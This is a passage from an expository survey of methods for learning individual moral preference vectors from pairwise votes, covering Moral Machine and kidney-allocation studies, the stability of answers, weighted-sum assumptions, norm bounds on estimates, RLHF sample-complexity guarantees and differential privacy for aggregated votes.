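The 28 volunteers preferred answers tailored to their vectors over the standard answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, 15 actively chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The low counts in the table exclude the votes used to learn the shared functions. For that stage, Barreto and colleagues derived an error bound that supports recruiting more people over collecting more votes from each. With a fixed number of people, the bound never falls to zero, however many votes each person casts. With a fixed total of votes, it is lowest when every vote comes from a different person. But the bound concerns how well accuracy on the training votes carries over to the population, and Ge and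 colleagues proved that one vote per person cannot reveal how people differ.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether the personal weights help at all. Bose and colleagues had reported 71% accuracy for new people in PRISM, against 61% for a single shared reward model. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, including the brackets and quotation marks, so a program could pick out the chosen answer by its punctuation. After they corrected this, the code's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the error had affected their published accuracies.

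Eldagla and colleagues then built a model in which each person's weights are a population vector plus a personal deviation, with a penalty on large deviations, much as in the hierarchical model. They fitted it to 200 people who had compared chatbot answers, with a median of 225 comparisons each. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. For 60 new people, fitting a deviation to between 5 and 50 comparisons was never more accurate than using the population vector alone, and with 5 comparisons it was about one point less accurate.

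The method could find personal preferences when they were strong enough. On artificial data with known differences between people, a person's own vector predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared vector predicted 52%. Eldagla and colleagues caution that real preferences may be weaker or take a form their model cannot capture.

None of these comparisons involved moral dilemmas. PRISM comes closest because its conversations cover value-laden subjects, but its participants were judging a chatbot's answers. Moral Machine voters may differ in more predictable ways, since Kim and colleagues did report a gain from individual weights.

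## Whether the vector describes what the person holds

A vector can predict a voter's choices well without describing the voter's moral view. To read it as a description, one has to assume four things:

1. The voter would give the same answers on another day.
2. The voter weighs the features and adds them up.
3. The features on the researchers' list are the ones that matter to the voter.
4. A choice between two outcomes expresses a judgment about what ought to happen.

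The Moral Machine data are of little use for testing these assumptions, because a typical visitor played one session and gave no reasons. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney.

### Whether answers stay the same

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online to make 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six pairs of patients in every session, swapping the patients left and right and reordering the features to make the pairs harder to recognise. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers.

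Stability here is the share of times a participant gave their more frequent answer to a repeated pair. Participants in the second study saw each pair up to 20 times. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 59% over 20 showings, since one side usually comes up more often by chance.

| Second study | Easy pair: patient A | Easy pair: patient B | Contested pair: patient A | Contested pair: patient B |
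|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
| Share of all choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |
| Average stability of the pair | 99.0% | | 86.4% | |

Average stability ranged from 85.8% to 87.9% across the second study's three contested pairs, and from 99.0% to 99.6% across the three easy pairs. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any of the six pairs.

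Carelessness doesn't seem to cause the switching. Participants in the second study had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. When they departed from their usual answer to the contested pair in the table, they took longer, an average of 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the switching either, since the patients in each of the table's two pairs differ in all five features.

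A defender of the vector can reply that a random utility model predicts this pattern. A voter whose β never changes picks the higher-scoring option 86% of the time when the two scores are 1.1 apart, and more than 99% of the time when they are 2.5 apart. Consistent with this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's votes and found that, on the contested pairs, people were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43).

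That correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in stability. Some of the correlation also follows from the method, because the researchers fitted the weights to votes that included the repeated pairs, and when a participant keeps switching on a pair, the fitted scores of its two options become closer. But the researchers also rescaled every vector to an ℓ2 norm of 1, which removes the information in its length about the person's consistency and may have weakened the correlation.

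A random utility model also draws new noise for every vote, so it can't represent someone who favours long-waiting patients all Monday and patients with dependents all Tuesday. To look for such changes, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two sessions' models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. They used logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees and don't assume a weighted sum. For comparison, they simulated voters who applied a fixed list of rules without error.

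| Average agreement between two sessions' models | Logistic, first study | Logistic, second study | Random forest, first study | Random forest, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same participant | 84.8% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Same simulated rule-follower | 90.3% | 89.3% | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The rule-follower's models disagree about a tenth of the time only because 60 votes do not fully determine a model. Boerstler and colleagues take the lower figures for real people as evidence that participants change how they decide from one session to the next. But a voter with constant weights β and ordinary noise would also produce lower figures than an error-free rule-follower, so this comparison can't separate changing weights from noise. A better benchmark would be a simulated voter with fixed weights who errs as often as the participant does.

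Even if noise could account for all the switching, that noise could have different causes. The participant may be indifferent between the two patients, and then their answers can vary while their way of deciding stays the same. Or they may still be making up their mind. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about the same kind of choice. While explaining their reasons, four of them changed their opinion about whether a feature mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours should not count, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. A vector fitted to votes from before and after such a change describes neither opinion.

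People are also least consistent on close calls, which are the most informative votes. Nearly everyone agrees on the easy pairs, so we learn little from them about how a particular person weighs a dependent against years of life. Knowing who is unstable helps little with prediction. When Sheraz and colleagues added a measure of stability to their group model, the accuracy of their best method rose from 91.5% to 91.7% in one dataset and by less than 0.1 percentage points in the other.

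### Whether people weigh and add

Kim and colleagues justify the weighted sum partly by its history. Jeremy Bentham described the right decision as the one that maximises a sum of trade-offs, and some psychologists hold that even young children judge by trading off abstract values. But people interviewed about who should receive a kidney often described reasoning that wasn't a weighted sum.

Some people decided by the most important feature and used the others only to break ties. A weighted sum can reproduce a strict order like this if the features have a limited range. Suppose a voter always saves the side with more children and compares adults only when both sides have the same number of children. With at most five characters on each side, weights of 6 for a child and 1 for an adult reproduce every choice, because one extra child outweighs five adults.

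The imitation fails outside that range, and even within it the model misestimates the voter's certainty. Under the voter's actual rule, saving one child over five adults is as certain as saving one child over one adult. With these weights and Thurstone-Mosteller noise, the model gives the first choice a probability of only 84% and the second a probability of nearly 100%.

Thresholds are a bigger problem. One interviewee saw dependents as "more binary", because losing a parent is an enormous loss whether one child suffers it or two. Suppose such a voter gives having any dependents the same weight as ten extra years of life, and gives further dependents no weight.

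| Patient A | Patient B | Voter's scores | Voter's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dependent, 10 years gained | No dependents, 15 years gained | 20 against 15 | A |
| 2 dependents, 10 years gained | 1 dependent, 15 years gained | 20 against 25 | B |

In both rows, patient A has one more dependent than patient B and five fewer years to gain. A weighted sum depends only on these differences, so it must favour A both times or B both times. If the voter judges each pair equally often, the best fit makes a dependent worth exactly five years and gives every choice a probability of 50%. The model therefore represents the voter as undecided, even though they answer each pair the same way every time. Replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature would solve the problem, but the researcher has to know that this voter needs it.

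Another interviewee put years of life first and looked at dependents "only if the first factor is close". Suppose that "close" means a difference of five years or less, and that there are three patients:

- Patient X would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- Patient Y would gain 15 years and has one dependent.
- Patient Z would gain 10 years and has two dependents.

The voter prefers Y to X and Z to Y, because the patients in each pair are close in years and the voter then decides by dependents. But the voter prefers X to Z, because a ten-year difference is not close. These choices form a cycle, so no formula that gives each patient a single score, however complicated, can reproduce all three.

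Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some also made the effect of one feature depend on another, for example by counting dependents only if the patient was young. Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions.

The interviews also give some support to the weighted sum. A few participants awarded each patient points and compared the totals. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighting the features was closest to their own, although they could only rank the weights, not put numbers on them. Each participant judged only three pairs, and the reasons people give aloud may differ from their actual reasons.

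Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) turned such accounts into a two-stage model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. The model first learns how a person edits each feature, for instance by ignoring it or applying a threshold, and then adds up the edited values. How a feature is edited can depend on one other feature. The researchers fitted the model to the choices of 55 people from the two stability studies, with over 300 choices per person on average, and held back 30% of the choices for testing. They also simulated five deciders who used rules from the interviews.

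| Average accuracy on held-back choices | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated rule-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, modelling the rules improved prediction by one percentage point at most. This small gain favours the weighted sum, but a weighted sum also predicted 85% of the choices of simulated deciders that used thresholds, diminishing returns and tie-breaks (last column). High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a person weighs and adds. By the same reasoning, the two-stage model's accuracy doesn't show that people follow the rules it finds. The patients also had only zero, one or two dependents, which leaves little room for a threshold to affect the score.

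For one participant, the two-stage model predicted 78% of choices and the weighted sum 76%, but the two models describe different moral views. According to the two-stage model, the person cared about years of life only when a patient had no dependents, and a second dependent added little to the first. The weighted sum gives a fixed weight to each additional decade of life and a fixed weight to each additional dependent. Either model could predict this person's votes about equally well, so the votes barely help in choosing which one describes the person's view.

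The two-stage model still gives each patient one score, so it can't represent a voter who chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions describe an ideal process and that real decisions sometimes violate them. They ask whether a model that rules out these violations describes how people decide or an idealised version of it.

Larger datasets reveal patterns that a weighted sum misses. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used 15.2 million Moral Machine votes on dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. Their weighted sum had 22 parameters, including penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and their neural network had more than 3,000. The weighted sum predicted better from small samples, but the network overtook it as the data grew. Adding principles that cover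 the ways two groups can differ, such as by sex or age, closed much of the gap.

However, both models describe all voters at once. If each person judges by a weighted sum but their weights differ, the population may not behave like a single weighted sum. The result therefore shows that one vector for everyone is too simple, but it leaves open whether a separate vector for each voter would also be too simple.

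### Whether the listed features are the ones that matter

The kidney interviewees shared Noothigattu and colleagues' doubts about using gender. Almost all of them said, unprompted, that attributes such as race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not be considered. The characters in Moral Machine differ by sex and profession but not by race, so its designers had already made one moral decision about what voters could take into account.

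Voters' preferences about gender still affect their votes when the model leaves gender out. A voter who always saves women would look erratic on dilemmas that set women against men. Some of the preference could also show up in the weight on a related feature. For example, if the model dropped gender but kept pregnancy, a general preference for women would look like extra concern for pregnant women.

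A designer could instead fit the vector with gender included, then set the gender weight to zero before using it. This keeps more of gender's influence out of the other weights, but on gender the edited vector expresses the designer's view rather than the voter's. Gender should therefore be an input if the aim is to describe how someone votes. Whether to include it in a vector that steers a car is a separate decision.

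Leaving out probabilities and degrees of harm has the opposite effect, because the votes then contain no information about something people may care about a great deal. Suppose a car must either kill one person for certain or expose five people to a 30% risk of death each. One voter wants the fewest expected deaths and would sacrifice the one person, since the alternative would kill 1.5 people on average. Another thinks it is wrong to kill someone for certain to spare others a risk. On Moral Machine, where everyone on the losing side dies, these two could cast identical votes and receive identical vectors.

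Researchers could multiply each character by the probability of death and keep the same weights, but this would assign the first voter's view to both voters. Serious injury raises the same difficulty, because researchers can't tell from votes about deaths what fraction of a death a lost leg should count as. In the kidney study, the number of years gained was an estimate, and two interviewees still wanted to use it cautiously because nobody can guarantee those years.

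The same feature can also matter to different people for different reasons. Some interviewees saw time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, others saw it as a measure of suffering on dialysis, and others thought it fair to serve first whoever had waited longest. Obesity mattered to some because it might affect the operation and to others because they held the patient responsible for it. Two people who give waiting time the same weight could therefore disagree if a better treatment made the wait painless.

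Interviews can bring out these reasons, and Keswani and colleagues suggest adding short discussions to surveys. Some participants also said they needed more information about the patients and might change their answer if they had it. In a survey, they have to guess the missing details, and their guesses may differ from one session to the next.

### Whether a choice expresses a moral judgment

Some recorded choices almost certainly express no moral view. In one Moral Machine dilemma, a car was heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. More than 99% of the 649 people recorded as judging it chose to let the car kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues suspect noise in the data, because both their weighted sum and their neural network predicted that most people would save the humans.

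Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from hasty or poorly informed users to cancel out in the average, but an individual user's vector still reflects that person's careless votes.

People who answer carefully may still choose what they prefer rather than what they think is right. *Moral Machine* visitors choose the outcome they prefer, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that the utilities inferred from such choices don't establish whether a decision is ethical. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes a similar point about using the dilemmas to test machines, since the data can only measure how people label a case on average. Before asking whether a group's average has any moral authority, we need to know whether each voter's vector captures that person's own moral judgment.

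There is a reasonable case that the vector can describe the moral views a person holds. The choices concern strangers, so voters have nothing to gain from either answer. Researchers can also word the question to ask for a judgment, as Boerstler and colleagues did when they asked who *should* get a kidney instead of whom the participant would give it to.

The wording doesn't remove the ambiguity entirely. Keswani and colleagues asked their interviewees to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. When the interviewees later described how they had decided, many confused their own strategy with the one they would recommend as a policy. A person can sensibly hold both, for example by favouring a parent in a single case while thinking hospitals should ignore parenthood, and a vote doesn't show which of the two produced it.

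Three interviewees felt biased towards certain features and hoped that an AI system would be more objective. One such bias was valuing a patient's dependents because of their own experience as parents. A model fitted to such a parent's votes would give dependents a positive weight, which would be treated as part of the parent's moral view even though the parent considers it a bias to be corrected.

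## What a bound on the vector's length does to the estimate

Separable votes have no best vector, so Wang and colleagues limit the vector's length. Their estimate of a voter's β is the vector that maximises

log-likelihood(β), subject to |β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_d| ≤ B

where d is the number of features. The condition says that the ℓ1 norm may not exceed the norm bound, B.

They give two reasons for bounding the vector's length. First, the bound guarantees that an estimate exists, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a closed, bounded region. Second, it limits how far the estimate can move when a voter's data change. Two vectors with norms of at most B are never more than 2B apart, and the privacy method relies on this. In their experiments, B is 2.

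The bound guarantees that at least one estimate exists, but there may be several. In one proof, Wang and colleagues consider a voter with a single informative vote, in which the chosen outcome is ahead by 1 on every feature. Any non-negative weights that add up to B give the same gap between the outcomes, so putting all of B on one feature fits as well as spreading it evenly. Their conclusion that each weight comes out close to B/d therefore does not follow.

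### When B fixes the length

For separable votes, the estimate always has a norm of exactly B. Because the votes are separable, some vector u has u·V > 0 for every vote. If the best allowed vector β had a norm below B, then β + tu would also be within the bound for a small enough t > 0. Every gap would grow from β·V to β·V + t(u·V), making every vote more probable. Then β would not be the best allowed vector, so its norm must be B.

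The proof works for any norm and for both logistic and normal noise. It also covers quasi-complete separation, because in that case u raises at least one gap and lowers none.

A Moral Machine voter with 13 linearly independent difference vectors therefore gets an ℓ1 norm of exactly 2 when B is 2, however they voted. The votes still influence the direction, but so does B. Take the voter who chose one child over one adult and three adults over one child:

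| B | Weights (adult, child) | Worth of a child in adults | Probability of choosing the child over one adult | Probability of choosing three adults over the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.29, 0.21) | 0.71 | 47% | 75% |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.55) | 1.22 | 54% | 79% |
| 2 | (0.77, 1.23) | 1.61 | 68% | 86% |
| 4 | (1.41, 2.59) | 1.84 | 88% | 95% |
| 8 | (2.71, 5.29) | 1.95 | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At B = 0.5, the model predicts that this voter would save the adult rather than the child, the opposite of how they voted. Some vectors within the bound reproduce both votes, but they fit the second vote less well. That vote involves larger numbers, so when the bound keeps the weights small, fitting it improves the program's objective more than fitting the first vote does.

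Voters who contradict themselves can have shorter vectors. Suppose someone judges each of these two dilemmas ten times, choosing the child over one adult seven times and the three adults over the child eight times. The maximum likelihood estimate is about (0.68, 1.21). Its norm is 1.89, which is below 2, so the bound doesn't change the estimate. If the voter makes each choice only six times out of ten, the estimate is about (0.25, 0.51) and the norm is 0.76.

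If the rate were nine times out of ten, the weights would be (1.28, 2.56), with a norm of 3.84. A bound of 2 on the norm reduces them to about (0.72, 1.28). The bound therefore changes the ratio of the weights as well as their size, lowering the worth of a child from 2 adults to about 1.8.

### Diamonds, circles and unit length

The choice of norm matters as well as the value of B. If the horizontal axis shows the weight on adults and the vertical axis shows the weight on children, an ℓ1 bound of 2 confines the vector to a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, 2 units from the origin, while an ℓ2 bound of 2 confines it to a circle of radius 2 around the origin.

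Suppose a voter saves two adults and three children rather than one adult and one child, so V is (1, 2). All the vectors that give this vote a particular gap lie on a straight line, and the gap grows as the line slides up and to the right. The line last touches the diamond at the top corner, (0, 2), and the circle at about (0.89, 1.79). The ℓ1 bound therefore gives an estimate in which adults have no weight, while the ℓ2 bound gives one in which an adult has half the weight of a child. The vote doesn't support either estimate, because anyone who wants to save more people would have cast it.

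An ℓ1 bound favours vectors with few non-zero weights because the diamond's corners lie on the axes, where all but one weight is zero. A standard result in linear programming implies that there is always an ℓ1 estimate with no more non-zero weights than the voter has votes. An estimate from 13 votes on 23 features can therefore have ten or more zero weights, which would make the voter look indifferent to those features. An ℓ2 bound tends to spread weight over every feature that varied in the voter's dilemmas.

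A voter's preference vector may realistically have few non-zero weights. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) argue that people usually decide by a handful of factors, such as price, camera quality and interface design when choosing a phone. They prove that if only k of the d features matter, the lowest achievable squared error in the gaps shrinks in proportion to k log(d/k)/n instead of d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. An ℓ1 penalty comes close to this rate under some conditions on the comparisons. For three features out of 23, k log(d/k) is about 6 rather than 23, so the error could be substantially lower for voters who ignore the other 20. Wang and colleagues, however, chose the ℓ1 norm to suit their privacy method and do not claim that moral preferences are sparse.

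A third option is to fix the length at 1, as Boerstler and colleagues did with the kidney votes. This keeps only the direction. The voter above who made each choice six times out of ten and the one who made each choice nine times out of ten have vectors of very different lengths that point the same way, so both become (0.45, 0.89). Fixing the length also stretches short vectors, which a bound never does, so a nearly undecided voter looks as committed as anyone else.

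### The limit as B grows

In the table for the two-vote voter, the worth of a child approaches two adults as B increases. This is the maximum-margin direction, the one that gradient descent also settles on. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, proved that estimates from separable data approach this direction whenever the penalty C for a vote falls fast enough as its gap t increases:

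C((1 − ε)t) / C(t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every ε between 0 and 1

The condition means that, once gaps are large, a gap even 1% smaller carries a penalty many times greater. The vote with the smallest gap then accounts for almost the whole penalty, so any extra length is best used to widen that gap. Rosset and colleagues show that the logistic model meets the condition. The normal model does too, because −log Φ(t) falls roughly like e^(−t²/2)/t. Their theorem concerns a penalty on length that shrinks to zero, but their *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (2004) also describes the same limit for an ℓ1 bound that is gradually relaxed.

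The direction the estimate approaches as B grows depends on the norm. For the single vote with V = (1, 2), an ℓ1 bound puts all the weight on children however large B becomes, while an ℓ2 bound keeps the weights in a ratio of one to two. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) shows that if the estimates under a growing ℓ2 bound settle on a direction, gradient descent with no bound settles on the same one. So if Noothigattu and colleagues estimated their vectors by gradient descent, raising B in the method of Wang and colleagues would not necessarily recover those vectors.

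The maximum-margin direction is also not necessarily the best estimate of a voter's preferences. Rosset and colleagues leave open how well such vectors predict. They suspect that estimates with some limit on length usually predict better, though they have seen maximum-margin models perform reasonably well in practice.

### What B implies for a single choice

The bound also limits the probability the model can assign to any choice. The gap β·V can't exceed the ℓ1 norm of β times the largest absolute value in V. With B = 2 and features that differ by at most 1, the gap is at most 2, so no choice gets a probability above Φ(2), or about 98%. In the logistic model, the ceiling is 88%.

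Larger counts loosen this limit. If a Moral Machine dilemma has five girls on one side and one man on the other, the count of girls differs by 5, and the gap can reach 10, which makes the choice practically certain.

When voters care about many things, their predicted probabilities fall further below the highest value the bound allows. A voter who spreads a norm of 2 evenly over eight features has a weight of 0.25 on each, so when two outcomes differ by 1 on only one feature, the model predicts the choice with a probability of only 60%. The bound also weakens predictions for a voter who always saves more children and uses adults only to break ties. Weights of 6 on children and 1 on adults have a norm of 7, and scaling them down to a norm of 2 lowers the predicted chance of saving one child over five adults from 84% to 61%.

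An ℓ2 bound allows a larger gap between two outcomes than an ℓ1 bound of the same size when the outcomes differ in many features. Four weights of 1 have an ℓ2 norm of 2, and if all four features differ by 1 in the voter's favoured direction, the gap is 4. Under an ℓ1 bound of 2, the gap could not exceed 2.

### Bounds on weights and bounds on features

In one of their privacy methods, Wang and colleagues also bound the features that describe the dilemmas. They scale these features so that every outcome has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1/2, which keeps the norm of V at or below 1. This scaling places no limit on β.

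The two bounds interact because a weight's size depends on the unit of its feature. Suppose a person in the kidney studies gives a weight of 0.1 to each year of life gained and 0.5 to each dependent, so the ℓ1 norm is 0.6. If the researcher records decades instead of years, the first weight becomes 1 and the norm becomes 1.5. Both vectors give every choice the same probability, but only the first satisfies a bound of 1. An ℓ1 bound therefore favours features whose units give them large values. Dividing each feature by its typical spread would remove the dependence on units, but the weights would then depend on which dilemmas the researcher asked about.

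The redundant total in the Moral Machine features has a similar effect, because it lets a vector with a small norm represent equal concern for everyone. Without the total, a voter who gives each of the 20 character types a weight of 0.1 has an ℓ1 norm of 2, so even this mild concern would use up a bound of 2. With the total, a single weight of 0.1 on the number of characters represents the same preferences with a norm of 0.1, which leaves nearly the whole bound for other concerns.

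Imposing both bounds at once could leave the model unable to represent strong preferences. An outcome that saves five girls has a 5 in the count of girls and a 5 in the total, so its ℓ2 norm is at least 7. Reducing this norm to 1/2 would require dividing all outcomes by the same number, at least 14. With B = 2 as well, no gap could exceed about 0.7, and the model could never assign any choice a probability above 76%.

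### Why learning theory assumes a bound

Theorists who study how well preferences can be learned from comparisons nearly always assume that the true parameters are bounded. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) assumed a known bound on the size of each parameter in Thurstone's model. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) showed that maximum likelihood achieves the best possible error, up to constant factors, in the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models.

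One reason to assume a bound on the vector's length is that the estimate can be infinite without one. This is also the first reason Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019) give in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*. When every item in a contest has its own quality score, there is always some chance that one item beats all the others, and its estimated score is then infinite. They point out that this makes the expected squared error of the unconstrained estimate infinite too.

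The other reason is that the curve linking gaps to probabilities flattens out as gaps grow. In the logistic model, gaps of 0 and 1 mean probabilities of 50% and 73%, which can be distinguished with a few dozen votes. Gaps of 5 and 6 mean 99.3% and 99.8%, and distinguishing those takes far more votes. Bounding the gaps keeps the slope of the curve from falling below a fixed minimum. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) explicitly restricts the estimate to a bounded set for this purpose, so that the minimum slope follows from the bounds on weights and features and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

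Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extended the 2015 result to outcomes described by features. They were studying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers use a reward model to train a language model. They assume that weights have an ℓ2 norm of at most B and features one of at most L. With probability at least 1 − δ,

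error ≤ C × √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ], where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB))

The error is roughly the typical mistake in the gaps of the pairs that people judged, C is a constant, and λ is a small positive number that the analyst chooses. The important quantity is γ, the slope of the logistic curve at a gap of LB. Ignoring the λ term, the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows with 1/γ²:

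| LB | Slope γ | Comparisons needed, relative to LB = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | About 870 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | About 19 million |

With the raw Moral Machine counts, L is at least 7, so setting B = 2 makes LB at least 14 and the guarantee too loose to be of much use. The guarantee covers the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller because most dilemmas produce gaps far below the largest possible one.

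A loose bound can weaken the guarantee even for a voter with mild preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) gives each person an error factor based on the flattest slope that any vector with a norm of at most B could produce, regardless of the person's actual weights.

### Attempts to escape the exponential

Recent work has reduced the damage by choosing comparisons more carefully. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that collect new comparisons during training. If the system always compares its answers with those of a weak model, good and excellent answers both win nearly every time, so the results barely help to tell them apart. The paper's method instead compares them with answers from an earlier version of the system, which it updates at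 intervals as the system improves. The number of comparisons this method needs grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, whereas in all earlier guarantees for such systems it grew exponentially.

In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) study a program that repeatedly offers a person two options, learns which one they prefer and tries to lose as little reward as possible in total. If rewards lie between −S and S, the troublesome constant grows like e^(2S) and exceeds 22,000 at S = 5. In their bound on the total loss, this constant no longer multiplies the main term, which depends on the slope at the best option, but it still appears in a smaller term.

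Some purposes don't require estimating the size of the gap. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) try only to learn which option in each pair the person prefers, assuming there are no exact ties. Their program concentrates on pairs where either option could still be the preferred one, and these tend to be near-ties, where the curve is steepest. The main term in the number of questions it needs is the best possible up to a constant factor, but that factor still depends on a bound on the gaps.

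All three methods choose their questions as they go, so they can't use Moral Machine votes already cast. Learning only which option wins would also not be enough for the averaging step, which uses the sizes of the weights.

The theory is also little help in choosing B, because it assumes the bound is known. Setting B exactly at the true limit can also bias the estimates. Wang, Shah and Ravi simulated 25 items with true scores spread evenly from −1 to 1, and compared every pair five times. When they confined the estimates to the same range, the top items came out too low on average and the bottom ones too high. An estimate for an item at the limit can err inwards but not outwards, so the errors don't cancel. Widening the range to between −2 and 2 greatly reduced this bias and kept the squared error at the best possible rate. But each item took part in 120 comparisons, and for a voter whose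 votes are separable, a wider bound just produces a longer vector.

In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, the true vectors don't satisfy the bound. They drew ten weights for each voter, and under their settings the ℓ1 norm of a true vector averages about 9.2, more than four times the bound of B = 2. Their method still achieved high accuracy with enough voters, because they measured only whether the true and estimated vectors picked the same outcome, which depends on the vectors' directions rather than their lengths.

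## How much one voter or one vote can change the result

Capping the length of every vector also limits how far any one voter can shift the average. Wang and colleagues use this limit to calculate how much random noise they need to add to hide a single voter's contribution.

### Why moral votes are sensitive

A Moral Machine session asks people to choose between women and men, fit and unfit people, and people of higher and lower status. The answers may reveal attitudes that a voter would want to hide from an employer or a government. *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Cai, Chakraborty and Wang, 2025) mentions a more direct survey, in which 98 students compared extreme statements about immigrants, and points out that respondents could suffer if their views became public.

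Publishing only an average can still reveal how one person voted. Suppose a researcher publishes the mean vector of 200 voters, then publishes the new mean after one more person votes. Anyone can multiply each mean by its number of voters and subtract the first result from the second to get the new voter's exact vector. Applying that vector to the dilemmas would usually show how the person answered each one.

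Trained models can leak information too. Wang and colleagues cite an attack on a face-recognition model that recovered a recognisable image of someone in the training data. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) trained a language model on regions' average answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects including politics, religion and gender. An attacker with access to the model's parameters had a high chance of telling which region a set of answers came from, though the attack did not identify individuals.

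### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one contribution. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in a single unit, such as one voter or one record. A randomised procedure Y is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

P(Y(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(Y(D′) is in S)

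Suppose an attacker knows every vote except one and thinks that vote is equally likely to have gone either way. After seeing the result, the attacker's confidence in the right answer can rise to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest change in any probability | Attacker's greatest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 99.995% |

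The guarantee doesn't prevent conclusions about people in general. If the average shows that nearly everyone would save the young, an attacker can guess that a particular person would too, whether or not that person voted.

Companies have used fairly large values of ε. According to Wang and colleagues, Google Chrome allows up to 2 for each piece of data and 9 for each user. Apple reported between 1 and 2 for each piece of data per day, but outside researchers found that the figure could reach 16.

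The usual way to meet the guarantee is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|/s). The sensitivity Δ is the most that replacing one unit can move the weights in total, and the scale s is Δ/ε. Replacing one unit then changes the density at any published vector by a factor of at most e^(Δ/s) = e^ε. The changes in the separate weights add up in the exponent, so this method needs sensitivity measured in the ℓ1 norm.

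### Four kinds of protection

Wang and colleagues distinguish four cases by what the noise must hide and who adds it. The noise can hide everything one person contributed (voter-level privacy) or a single vote (record-level privacy). If voters trust the aggregator, they can send it their exact vectors, and it adds noise once, to the average. If they don't, each voter adds noise before sending anything and can choose their own value of the privacy parameter ε.

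| What the noise hides | Who adds the noise | Wang and colleagues' name | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole voter | Trusted aggregator | VLCP | 2B/N |
| One record | Trusted aggregator | RLCP | 2B/N |
| A whole voter | Each voter | VLDP | 2B |
| One record | Each voter | RLDP | 2B |

The voter-level sensitivities follow from the norm bound. Suppose one of N voters is replaced and the vector β becomes β′. Everyone else's vector cancels out of the difference between the two means, so

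ℓ1 distance between the means = ‖β − β′‖₁ / N ≤ (‖β‖₁ + ‖β′‖₁) / N ≤ 2B/N

Replacing a voter whose weight on children is B with one whose weight is −B, for example, reaches the limit. When each voter sends a separate vector, the sensitivity is 2B because there is no division by N.

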